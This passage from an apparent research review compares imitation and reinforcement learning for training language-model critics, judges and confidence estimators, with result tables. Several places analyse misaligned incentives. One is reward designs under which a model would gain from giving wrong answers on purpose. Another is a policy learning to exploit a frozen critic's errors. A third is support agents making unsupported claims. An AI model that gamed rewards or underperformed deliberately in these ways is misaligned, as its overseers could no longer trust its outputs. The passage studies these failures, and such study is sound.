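- The critique earns m/n + h, where m is the number of correct final answers among n sampled after it. The penalty h is −1 if the critique objects to a correct answer or finds nothing wrong with an incorrect one, and 0 otherwise.
- The final answer earns 1 + α if it is correct, where α is a bonus.

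Suppose the model objects to a correct answer, but seven of eight final answers are still right. A refinement reward alone would give the critique 0.875, and the penalty lowers this to −0.125. In effect, h adds a verdict reward to a refinement reward, so if the model rejects a wrong answer for a false reason, a low m/n is the only possible sign of the error.

The rewards also discourage deliberate mistakes. A correct first answer that the model approves and keeps earns up to 3 + α in total, while a wrong one that it detects and corrects earns at most 2 + α.

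Bao and colleagues counted how often critiques turned wrong answers right and right answers wrong. They don't name the benchmark, but the results for the other methods match those on MATH. All figures are percentages of problems.

| Model and training | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, imitation | 51.9 | 51.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeekMath, SCoRe | 52.3 | 53.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
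| DeepSeekMath, SCOP | 53.2 | 57.4 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, imitation | 73.9 | 72.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5, SCoRe | 72.1 | 74.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5, SCOP | 71.3 | 76.6 | 11.7 | 6.4 |

After imitation alone, both models did slightly more harm than good when they revised. SCOP reversed this, though in different ways. The DeepSeekMath model both repaired more answers and spoiled fewer. The Qwen model became a more active critic, repairing far more answers but also spoiling a few more, and its first answers got worse. (Elsewhere in the paper, SCOP's final accuracy on MATH is 60.4% and 78.6%, two to three points higher than here.)

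The next table gives average final accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with parts of the method removed.

| Training | DeepSeekMath | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation stage only | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| Imitation, then more imitation of the model's own successes | 63.5% | 72.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement without the critique reward | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| Full SCOP | 68.8% | 78.4% |

More imitation, even of the model's own outputs, was a poor substitute for reinforcement. The critique reward accounted for about five points, more than half of the gain from the reinforcement stage. In a further experiment, rewarding sound critiques with +1, as well as penalizing unsound ones with −1, raised accuracy by another 1.4 to 2.3 points. Bao and colleagues didn't try reinforcement without the imitation stage, so their results don't show whether the 60,000 examples were necessary.

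Self-critique helped most on problems of medium difficulty. The easiest problems left little to correct. On the hardest, the model may have known too little either to avoid mistakes or to find them afterward, since the same model wrote and critiqued the answers.

### A critique after every step

After the imitation stage, Xu and colleagues' model, which critiques each step of a mathematical solution before writing the next, still approved nearly everything. It marked only 4% of its final answers as wrong, although 27% were wrong.

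Their reinforcement stage rewards a correct final answer, a correct verdict on that answer and proper formatting. The verdict reward applies only to critique tokens, so it doesn't directly teach the model to write solutions that are easy to judge, though solutions and critiques still depend on the same weights. Training omits the verdict reward for about the first 450 steps. It then switches every 40 steps between rewarding answers and rewarding verdicts, because the two objectives can produce conflicting weight updates.

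The table gives averages over five benchmarks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected, so a critic that approves everything scores 0.

| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | F1, final answers | F1, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 98.8% | 11.4% | 20.0 | 45.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 34.3 | 46.4 |
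| Imitation, then reinforcement with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 56.1 | 67.4 |

In the last row, the verdict reward raised the share of wrong answers rejected by 21 points and lowered the share of correct answers accepted by 6. This shows that the model did not just object more often, because adding objections at random would have raised the rejection rate for correct answers at least as much as for wrong ones. The first row is harder to compare with the others because only 54% of the outputs after imitation contained a readable final verdict, against about 80% after reinforcement.

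The model's verdicts on individual steps also improved, although the reward depended only on the last verdict. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels. On one benchmark, it labeled almost twice as many steps incorrect as the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 did, but the model's F1 was nearly the same with either set of labels.

Better critiques didn't help the model solve problems, however. It solved 41.2% before any training, 39.1% after imitation and 48.4% after reinforcement. The trained model solved 48.5% when told to leave out the critiques. It could often tell that a step was wrong, but apparently gained nothing from writing critiques. Xu and colleagues don't report how many problems the model solved after reinforcement without the verdict reward, so the improvement over the base model may come entirely from practice at mathematics.

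Xu and colleagues also tried using the model's own verdicts on its steps as an extra reward for the solution, which gives the model a direct incentive to write steps it will approve. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They don't count this as a robust gain. All these results come from one training run per version, using a small model.

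### Stated confidence as self-evaluation

A model that must call its answer correct or incorrect can't express that it is 60% sure. If it can state a probability, training can also teach *calibration*, which means that answers given a confidence of 60% are right about 60% of the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method for this called RLCR. The model solves the problem, analyzes what might be wrong with its solution, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

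r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since the 1950s.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when q = p. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. With an honest confidence of 0.6, the model expects 0.36. If it claims to be certain, it expects 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. An ordinary reward for correctness would pay 0.6 on average in both cases. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

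This second property isn't automatic. With the Brier score alone, the honest 60% answer would get −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0, the highest possible reward. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness removes this incentive. That addition would not be enough with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, whose penalty has no upper limit. The honest 60% answer would then get 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The model would get a higher reward from deliberate mistakes whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

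The Brier term also helps with hard problems. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they get the same correctness reward, which gives GRPO no training signal, but the Brier term still gives a higher reward to answers with lower stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model directly with reinforcement learning. Because its analyses of mathematics problems were rather generic, they also trained a version that began with imitation. They took 500 of the base model's solutions, had DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each, and trained the model on both. The examples contained no confidence figures, so the model had to learn to state its confidence from the reward.

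In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

| Training on mathematics | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
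|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Imitation, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Imitation improved calibration only slightly but made the model considerably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this ability. A model that is right 73% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.73 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between answers.

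Imitation reduced accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, below that of the base model. Damani and colleagues suspect that this training erased some of the model's earlier knowledge. The drop is large for only 500 examples, especially since the base model had generated the solutions in them.

The RLCR experiments also tested a separate critic, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether answers from the correctness-only model were right. On mathematics, the critic had a calibration error of 0.10 and a ranking score of 0.78, about as good as the best self-evaluating model. On other tasks, its calibration error was 0.27 or 0.33, depending on its training loss, which was worse than both versions of RLCR. Using one model for both jobs therefore had no clear disadvantage here, although the separate critic started from the same base model and may have had many of the same blind spots.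 RLCR still left the model overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. When it gave several mutually exclusive answers to one question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 1.

### Whether self-evaluation needs teaching

RLCR needs to know whether an answer is correct. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, adapted the idea to open-ended requests. Their model answers a request and then predicts the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measure agreement with the judge as

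( 1 − average error / 9 )²

so predictions that are off by two points on average score about 0.60. Zhang and colleagues argue that base models already have most of this ability, and that training only has to bring it out.

Their method, SEE, alternates the two kinds of training instead of finishing one before starting the other. Each cycle has two phases:

1. GRPO trains the whole output for ten steps. The reward is 0.7 times the judge's rating of the answer plus 0.3 times the agreement score, or −1 if the predicted scores are unreadable.
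2. A program selects up to 400 of the resulting answers, covering high and low scores as evenly as possible, and replaces the model's predictions with the judge's scores. The model then learns by imitation, with the loss applied only to the score tokens.

The second phase gives the model five exact targets per answer, whereas the reward in the first phase is a single number. Repeating the cycle keeps the predictions up to date as the answers change. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 cycles on 160 requests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They compared the trained model with a version trained by reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 requests, and with versions of SEE that each lacked one part.

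| Training | HelpSteer2, quality | HelpSteer2, agreement | Arena-Hard, quality | Arena-Hard, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.568 | 0.517 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.569 | 0.547 |
| Imitation of scores only | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.472 | 0.606 |
| Both, with imitation of the whole response | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.507 | 0.583 |
| Both, with randomly selected answers | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
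| Full SEE | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.609 |

Most of the improvement in the predictions came from imitation. On Arena-Hard, imitating the scores without reinforcement produced almost all of the gain in agreement. Reinforcement mainly improved the quality of the answers. Each row comes from one training run, but the advantage over reinforcement alone persisted when the researchers used equal batch sizes, and when two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored the outputs.

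Training only the score tokens lowered the measured quality of the model's answers, although Zhang and colleagues say it leaves the answer untouched. After imitation of scores alone (third row of the table), answer quality on Arena-Hard was almost 0.1 lower than before training, and it fell by similar amounts on the other two sets of open-ended requests. The mask determines which tokens contribute to the loss, but the update changes weights that the model also uses to write answers. The harm may be smaller than these scores suggest, since GPT-5.4 still chose the new answers over the base model's in 47% to 50% of direct comparisons.

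The evidence that the model already had this ability before training is also weaker than the title suggests. With a few examples in its prompt, the untrained model's agreement with the judge was between 0.50 and 0.70, which Zhang and colleagues describe as well above chance. But when the judge's score is 5, a uniformly random guess from 0 to 9 is off by only 2.5 points on average, which gives an agreement of about 0.52. Always predicting a typical score would do better still, but the paper doesn't report this baseline.

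The same objection applies to the other main measure. On HelpSteer2, the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable scores 77% of the time. Five scores chosen at random would include it 50% of the time. If the judge gave scores from 5 to 9 in 77% of cases, a model could reach 77% by ranking those five scores as most probable for every answer.

Some of the results suggest that the untrained model was doing something like this. Its predictions were better for middling scores than for very high or low ones, which would happen if it hardly distinguished between answers. In the two examples Zhang and colleagues print, it gave itself the same five scores both times (8, 8, 8, 2 and 2). One of those answers wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger, and the judge gave it 1 for correctness. After training, the model predicted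 8 for helpfulness in one example and 5 in the other, matching the judge both times.

The small number of requests is a better argument for a latent ability, but the model learned from more data than that number suggests. With eight answers per request at each step, the 15 cycles produced 19,200 answers for GPT-5.4 to score, and the imitation phases could use up to 6,000 of them. That is enough to teach a model a good deal about a judge's standards. Base models may well have some ability to judge their own answers. Separating that ability from what SEE taught would require comparing the untrained model's scores with the best constant prediction and testing whether they rise and fall with the judge's from one answer to the next.

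## Imitation alone, reinforcement alone and both, compared

To find out what each stage contributes, researchers need to compare four versions of the same critic: untrained, trained by imitation, trained by reinforcement, and trained by both. Many comparisons leave one out. The main results for CTRL and Critique-RL compare the full pipeline with imitation alone, so they show that reinforcement helps but not whether the critic needed imitation first. DeepSeek-GRM compares all four versions, and using both stages gained only about a point more than using either one alone. Other studies disagree more sharply, with some finding imitation indispensable and others finding it slightly harmful.

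### A four-way test on medical answers

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues trained all four versions of a pairwise judge for medical text, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Answers can be partly right in two of the five tasks, PICO and MedCalc. A PICO answer lists the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes mentioned in a clinical trial's abstract, and a MedCalc answer is calculated by putting values from a patient's notes into a clinical formula. The other three tasks, MedBullets, MedQA and PubMedQA, are multiple-choice.

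A program created the labels without new human ratings. It altered the known correct answer in several ways, scored each version against the original, and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. In one MedCalc pair, the answers estimate how fast a 71-year-old man's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. One answer uses the correct adjusted weight of 52.35 kg, and the other uses 52.7 kg. The results, 35.33 and 35.57 ml per minute, are both plausible, so the judge must calculate the weight from the man's height to be sure which answer is right.

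For the imitation stage, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote assessments of the training answers, some comparing two answers and some scoring one at a time. The judge trained for three epochs on the roughly 48,000 assessments that had the right format and verdict. For the reinforcement stage, the researchers used GRPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01). The judge wrote five critiques of each of about 27,000 pairs of answers and received a reward based on its verdicts. The researchers tested every version on 3,107 new pairs, taking the majority verdict from three attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the teacher in the last column.

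| Task (number of pairs) | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement | Both | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO (187) | 84 | 88 | 78 | 94 | 94 |
| MedCalc (839) | 65 | 71 | 57 | 75 | 79 |
| MedBullets (308) | 69 | 72 | 63 | 73 | 94 |
| MedQA (1,273) | 79 | 82 | 71 | 78 | 96 |
| PubMedQA (500) | 79 | 83 | 74 | 84 | 84 |
| Average of the five tasks | 75 | 79 | 69 | 81 | 89 |

Training with both stages gives the best average, two points above imitation alone. But this average counts each task equally, although MedQA has almost seven times as many pairs as PICO. If every pair counts equally, the two tie at about 78.6%. Compared with imitation alone, the two-stage judge gets roughly 50 fewer pairs right on MedQA and roughly 50 more across the other four tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues tested whether each version differed significantly from the untrained judge, but not whether these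 two differed significantly from each other.

The advantage of adding reinforcement comes mainly from PICO and MedCalc, where the average rises from 79% after imitation to 84% after both stages. On the multiple-choice questions, imitation alone averages 79% and both stages 78%. This is probably because a judge can check an extraction or a formula against the text it is given, so better reasoning leads to better verdicts. An exam question often depends on a medical fact that the judge may not have learned, and rewarding correct verdicts teaches facts slowly. On PICO and MedCalc together, the two-stage judge leads by four points whether the two answers are close in quality or far apart.

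The two-stage judge was also the most consistent. Its three verdicts on a pair included both right and wrong ones for 5% of pairs, compared with 6% after imitation alone, 7% after reinforcement alone and 8% before training. Unreadable verdicts made up 1.6% of its errors, compared with 2.8%, 3.6% and 2.3% for the other versions, in the same order. On average, about 1% or less of all verdicts were unreadable in every version, so the judge hardly needed imitation to learn the format.

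Reinforcement alone lowered the judge's score by six points on the task it was rewarded for. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the judge must learn about the field through imitation before reinforcement can help. A lack of knowledge could explain why the judge didn't improve, but it doesn't explain why it got worse.

The consistency figures suggest that few training groups were useful. If a verdict is right with probability p, three attempts give mixed results with probability 3s, where s = p(1 − p), and five attempts do so with probability 5s(1 − s), which is 1.25 to 1.67 times as high. The untrained judge gave mixed results on 8% of pairs in three attempts, so a training group of five would have contained both right and wrong verdicts only about 10% to 13% of the time, assuming similar pairs and sampling. The judge would have learned nothing from the other groups. A judge that guessed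 would give mixed results in 94% of groups, but this one tends to repeat its verdict, whether right or wrong.

But imitation made the verdicts slightly more consistent, which leaves even fewer mixed groups, and reinforcement still helped afterward. This shortage therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained each version only once, so an unsuitable setting could also have contributed. They tried Qwen models too, but dropped them because many outputs didn't follow the required format in the training software they used.

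### Results from other judges

*RM-R1* (2025) describes a typical two-stage judge. An instruction-tuned model first imitates synthesized examples of reasoning about answers, then learns from preference labels by reinforcement. These judges outperform larger models by up to 4.9% on average. The comparison is between finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show how much either stage contributed.

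Three other projects allow a closer comparison. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL to judge answers to questions about images. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to rate, from −1 to 3, how relevant a post on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu is to a search query. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to read part of a mathematical solution and predict the chance that the model writing it will get the right answer. PPO's value model makes the same kind of prediction, but this critic writes out its reasoning first.

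| Judge and measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical judge, correct verdicts (%) | 75 | 79 | 69 | 81 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1, average of two benchmarks (%) | 61.3 | 61.9–62.5 | 68.1 | 64.5–67.5 |
| Xiaohongshu judge, exact label (%) | – | 59.4–63.1 | – | 78.8–81.2 |
| Value critic, squared error (lower is better) | 0.299 | 0.137 | 0.056 | 0.051 |

Adding reinforcement to imitation improves results in every row. Adding imitation before reinforcement greatly improves the medical judge, barely changes the value critic and makes LLaVA-Critic-R1 slightly worse. All these figures measure discrimination or score accuracy, so they don't show whether imitation is needed to make critiques helpful for revising an answer. The main evidence on helpfulness, from CTRL and Critique-RL, doesn't include a critic trained by reinforcement alone.

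### An image judge that did better without examples

LLaVA-Critic-R1's data contained long explanations, written by GPT models, of why one answer was better. Wang, Li and colleagues left these out of reinforcement learning because they wanted the judge to develop its own way of comparing answers. They kept about 40,000 labelled pairs and based 90% of the reward on the correct preference and 10% on the correct format.

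To test whether explanations would have helped, they also trained three judges to imitate the explanations, using 113,000 examples that included the same 40,000 pairs. For the first judge they updated only the language model, for the second they also updated the layer that passes image information to it, and for the third they updated the whole network. All three then went through the same reinforcement stage.

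| Parts updated during imitation | After imitation | After reinforcement as well |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Language model and connecting layer | 62.3 | 66.1 |
| Whole network | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| None (no imitation) | – | 68.1 |

The three judges were almost equally good after imitation, but they gained less from reinforcement the more imitation had changed their networks. Four training runs can't establish a rule, but the pattern resembles the earlier results with TailSFT and proximal fine-tuning, in which the best model after imitation wasn't the best starting point for reinforcement.

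The best two-stage judge scored higher than the judge trained by reinforcement alone on MM-RLHF (77.0 against 74.7) but lower on VLRewardBench (57.9 against 61.5). Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that imitation followed by reinforcement has certain advantages when the only goal is good judgment. Their averages don't support this, because reinforcement alone scored higher on average across the two benchmarks.

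Imitation also made the model worse at answering questions itself. Its average score on seven visual perception tests fell from 58.6 before training to between 56.0 and 57.1 after imitation, but rose to 60.7 after reinforcement alone. Judges trained with imitation followed by reinforcement averaged 58.4 to 59.3.

Another experiment tested how much of the gain came from format. Asking the untrained model to reason before its verdict raised its judging score from 61.3 to 62.0, and reinforcement with a reward for format alone raised it to 62.6. Reinforcement with the full reward raised it to 68.1, so most of the improvement came from learning which answers were better, which the judge did without seeing any example critiques.

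### A value critic that outgrew its teacher

The value critic needs information about the model whose work it is judging, because a problem that is easy for one model may be nearly impossible for another. The prompt therefore gives that model's size and its average success rate. The critic reads the partial solution, reasons about it and gives a score from 0 to 10, which a program converts into a probability v. Its reward is

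1 − (r − v)²

where r is 1 if the finished solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. An unreadable score earns nothing. As with RLCR's Brier term, the critic earns most on average by stating the true probability.

The untrained critic's error of 0.299 is worse than that of a critic that always gives a score of 5. Such a critic would have an error of at most 0.25, since no true probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. Much of the gain from imitation may therefore come from learning to use the scale sensibly.

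GPT-5 wrote the 12,800 examples for the imitation stage. The critic trained on them had a prediction error of 0.137, close to GPT-5's own 0.129. When Shan and colleagues left the information about the solving model out of the prompt, GPT-5 and the critic both had an error of 0.164. Imitation seems to have brought the critic to GPT-5's level but no further. Reinforcement then cut the error to 0.051, well below GPT-5's, because the reward was based on the solutions' actual outcomes.

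Shan and colleagues call the imitation stage beneficial but not necessary. When they skipped it, reinforcement still brought the error down to 0.056. The difference was clearer in the length of the reasoning, which started out longer without imitation and fluctuated throughout training. With imitation, the length stayed within a narrow range, which is a practical advantage for this critic because it can write more than 30 separate assessments of one long solution.

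### A search judge that reasoned badly after imitation

The Xiaohongshu judge gives each post three scores, one after each step of its reasoning. It first compares the query with the post in general terms. It then checks whether any of the platform's special rules limits the score. For example, if a query asks for a comparison and the post covers only one of the items in detail, the score can be at most 1. Finally, it considers the results of both steps and gives a final score.

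Zeng and colleagues paid 25 trained annotators to label a million pairs of queries and posts. For imitation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote examples of the three-step reasoning, and the researchers kept those whose final score matched the annotators' label. A judge trained to imitate 150,000 of these examples gave the exact label 59.4% of the time. Another judge, trained on 200,000 examples with labels but no reasoning, was right 78.6% of the time.

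This gap is surprising, since every reasoning example ended in the right label. A plausible explanation is that the judge learned to reason like DeepSeek-R1 and so reached DeepSeek-R1's conclusions, which often differ from the annotators'. Filtering these disagreements out of the examples couldn't train the judge to avoid them.

Reinforcement learning on 50,000 more pairs fixed most of this. With standard GRPO and a verdict reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 80.9%. On rarely searched queries, the two-stage judge reached 77.0%, slightly below the 77.7% of the judge trained only to imitate labels, but it did better on the less common labels and could give reasons.

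Zeng and colleagues also changed GRPO so that the tokens of a critique no longer all share one advantage. Their version reinforces only the steps whose scores match the label when the critique's verdict is right, and penalizes only the steps whose scores don't match when the verdict is wrong. Accuracy rose to 81.2% on ordinary queries and 77.7% on unusual ones. The second step is supposed to set an upper limit, so a limit of 3 is valid for a post that deserves 2, but the training program oddly counts it as a mistake.

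The researchers don't give figures for reinforcement alone. In preliminary runs without imitation, the model often failed to follow the three-step instructions, which made training unstable. Imitation produced a poor judge but still had a clear purpose, because the reward for each step depends on finding a score at the end of that step.

### Training without any examples

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges directly with reinforcement learning. They turned many kinds of request, including ones whose answers no program can check, into comparisons between answers where the better one was known. The judges outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the larger DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper, the judges learned to set out criteria, compare answers with a reference answer of their own and recheck whether each answer was correct.

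Other developers try to teach these habits with example critiques, but a prompt can also supply some of them. The prompts that de Oliveira and colleagues adapted from J1 instruct the judge to state its criteria and, if possible, write an ideal answer before comparing. If the model follows such instructions even some of the time, reinforcement learning can reward good critiques from the start.

J1 makes the failure of reinforcement alone on medical text harder to explain, because de Oliveira and colleagues followed J1's method and its settings for models of that size. The method worked without imitation in J1, so its failure in one field is weak evidence that it needs imitation in general. It may work less well when most pairs differ in small details, as the medical pairs do.

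In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many of the comparisons in each area require complex reasoning, and found that supervised fine-tuning improved judges less in areas with a higher share of such comparisons. This correlation could partly reflect difficulty, since areas that require reasoning may be harder to improve by any method. The direct comparison is stronger evidence that imitation falls short, because their judges trained by reinforcement consistently did better than judges trained by imitation. The 7-billion-parameter version also beat DeepSeek-R1 by 2.79% in F1.

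Results on medical text fit this finding only in part. Imitation raised scores by 4 points on the structured tasks and 3 points on the multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement then added 5 points on the structured tasks but nothing on the multiple-choice questions.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) independently measures how consistent JudgeLRM's preferences are. The 7-billion-parameter judge was 14% less inconsistent than its base model, but the 3-billion-parameter judge was only 3% less inconsistent than its own. After training, the smaller judge was much more consistent on mathematics and safety but less consistent on factual questions.

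A study of customer support agents, rather than critics, also gives evidence against imitation. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) found that the records available to the agent didn't fully support about a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' replies. An agent that imitates those replies learns to make claims that its records don't support. Critics face the same risk when they imitate critiques whose writers had seen test results or a reference solution that the critic can't see.

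The researchers trained some versions of the model to imitate filtered examples from GPT-5.5 and trained others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A separate GPT-5.5 judge checked the answers for unsupported claims and broken rules.

| Training of the support agent | Answers with such faults | Conversations answered in text | Outcomes that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
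| Imitation, then reinforcement | 9.4% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Reinforcement | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

Reinforcement alone produced the lowest fault rate and the most answers, but it met the customer's need less often than imitation did. Its fault rate was only 0.8 points lower than the two-stage agent's. In other experiments, changing only the reward cut the fault rate from 26.7% to 8.6%, so this small difference means little unless both agents had exactly the same reward. In a live trial, Stoianov and colleagues found critical errors in 3.1% of reviewed conversations with the imitation agent and 0.9% with the reinforcement agent. The trial didn't include the two-stage agent.

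### The teacher's share of the gain

Unlike a judge trained by reinforcement alone, a judge trained by imitation and then reinforcement often learns from a stronger model. In the medical test, the two judges differ by 12 points. Some of this difference may come from imitation preparing the judge for reinforcement, and some from medical knowledge passed on by Claude Opus 4.6. De Oliveira and colleagues did not train a judge that could separate these effects, such as one that first imitates its own successful critiques.

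Zangooei and colleagues came closer to removing the teacher from the imitation stage. For each training answer, they sampled reasons from the small judge itself and used the larger model's reasons only when the small one couldn't reach the right verdict. Imitation on single answers raised the average macro-F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 74.5 to 87.9. The best frontier model they tested without training, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6. The labels probably contributed more to the gain than the larger model's reasons, because the judge can learn from them where the cutoff for each criterion lies. The study had no reinforcement stage, so it shows how much imitation can achieve with good labels, but not how much it would contribute to a longer pipeline.

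CTRL's critic also learned from examples it had written itself, and reinforcement produced the improvement in the revised programs. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from a teacher's knowledge, although hints from test results gave the model a different kind of information.

Two of the comparisons show limits to the teacher's importance. The value critic ended with less than half of GPT-5's error, and it kept nearly all of its improvement when the researchers skipped the teacher's examples. LLaVA-Critic-R1 did better without GPT's explanations than with them. Some of its labels also came from GPT models, however, so with reinforcement alone the judge produced its own reasoning but still learned some of the teacher's verdicts.

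### The cost of the extra training

Two stages also require more training. In the medical test, the imitation stage processed about 144,000 assessments (48,000 examples, three times each), and the reinforcement stage about 135,000 critiques (27,000 pairs, five critiques each). Shan and colleagues estimate the computation per parameter and token as 6 operations for training on existing text and 10 for a full step of GRPO, which also includes generating the text and computing its probabilities. Leaving prompts aside, if all the critiques were equally long, the two-stage judge would have used about 2.6 times as much computation as the imitation judge and 1.6 times as much as the reinforcement judge. Its two-point lead over the imitation judge might shrink if that judge were trained as much as the two-stage judge, on varied examples.

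Some of the other comparisons control for the amount of data. When Wang, Li and colleagues limited imitation to the 40,000 pairs that reinforcement used, the judge scored 62.0, compared with 68.1 from reinforcement. Zeng and colleagues found that 350,000 additional examples raised their imitation judge's accuracy by 3.6 points, while reinforcement on 50,000 pairs raised it by more than 21. Earlier, Bao and colleagues found that further imitation of a model's own successes was a poor substitute for reinforcement. None of these comparisons equalizes computation, since reinforcement samples several critiques for each pair. But an advantage that large is hard to attribute to computation alone when more than three times as many imitation examples raised accuracy so little.

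The value critic comes closest to a fair test of whether imitation should come first. Shan and colleagues estimate that the imitation stage took only about 2% of the computation used to prepare the critic, not counting what GPT-5 used to generate the examples. The versions with and without it therefore had almost the same amount of training, and their errors differed by only 0.005. Still, a stage that takes so little computation can be worthwhile even if it contributes little, especially if it keeps the critiques short.

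The two-stage judge tends to have the advantage of a teacher and extra training, so its wins may overstate the benefit of training in that order. In LLaVA-Critic-R1, the two-stage versions did no better on average than reinforcement alone, despite having more examples, more computation and a teacher's explanations.

### Starting models that already reason well

If imitation mainly teaches habits of reasoning, it should help less when a model already has them. The results roughly fit this prediction. Imitation before reinforcement added 12 points for the medical judge, which started from Llama 3.1, and 1.2 points for DeepSeek-GRM, which started from Gemma 2. It reduced the error of the value critic, which started from Qwen3, by 0.005, and lowered the scores of LLaVA-Critic-R1, which started from Qwen2.5-VL, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. But the tasks, examples and rewards also differed, so the starting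 model may not be the cause.

An untrained model's accuracy doesn't predict how much it gains from imitation before reinforcement learning. The medical judge was already right on 75% of comparisons before any training and gained the most, while the value critic started out worse than a constant guess and gained almost nothing. The gain may depend on whether the model can produce useful reasoning at least some of the time, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

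Wang, Li and colleagues also applied reinforcement directly to Llama-3.2-Vision and another image model, MiMo-VL, and report that both became better judges, so the problem isn't simply that Llama models need imitation and Qwen models don't.

Comparisons that change fewer things at once offer some support for the idea that imitation helps more when the model starts out weaker at the task. In RefCritic, imitation improved the verdicts of an ordinary Qwen model far more than those of a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, though the ordinary model's gain may be overstated. In the earlier experiments with a small Qwen model, imitation before reinforcement helped with logic puzzles but not with competition mathematics, which the base model was already better at.

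However, a model that is better at solving problems can be worse at judging. ThinkLite-VL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained by reinforcement to solve visual problems, scored 57.2 on the two judging benchmarks, compared with 61.3 for Qwen2.5-VL itself. Vision-R1, which had imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before its reinforcement stage, scored 32.3, although it was better than Qwen2.5-VL at visual mathematics. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained ThinkLite-VL as a judge, its score rose to 64.9, still below the 68.1 they reached by starting from Qwen2.5-VL. The judge trained from ThinkLite-VL was still the better problem solver of the two, so the best starting model depends on whether the developer wants only a judge or also a model that answers questions.

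## Using the trained critic to reward another model

Once a critic is trained, developers can freeze it and use its verdicts or scores to reward another model, called the policy here. Freezing keeps the reward standard stable, but it also leaves the critic's errors uncorrected. The policy can learn to exploit these errors without identifying them, because some of the many answers it writes are bad but happen to earn a high reward, and training makes similar answers more common.

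### When an error becomes a target

Random errors do limited harm. Suppose that a critic approves a share a of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, whatever the answers look like. If the policy is right with probability P, its expected reward is

f + P · (a − f)

which rises with P as long as a is larger than f. With a = 0.86 and f = 0.29, an improvement from P = 0.5 to P = 0.6 raises the expected reward by 0.057 instead of 0.1. The policy learns more slowly, but it still does best by being right.

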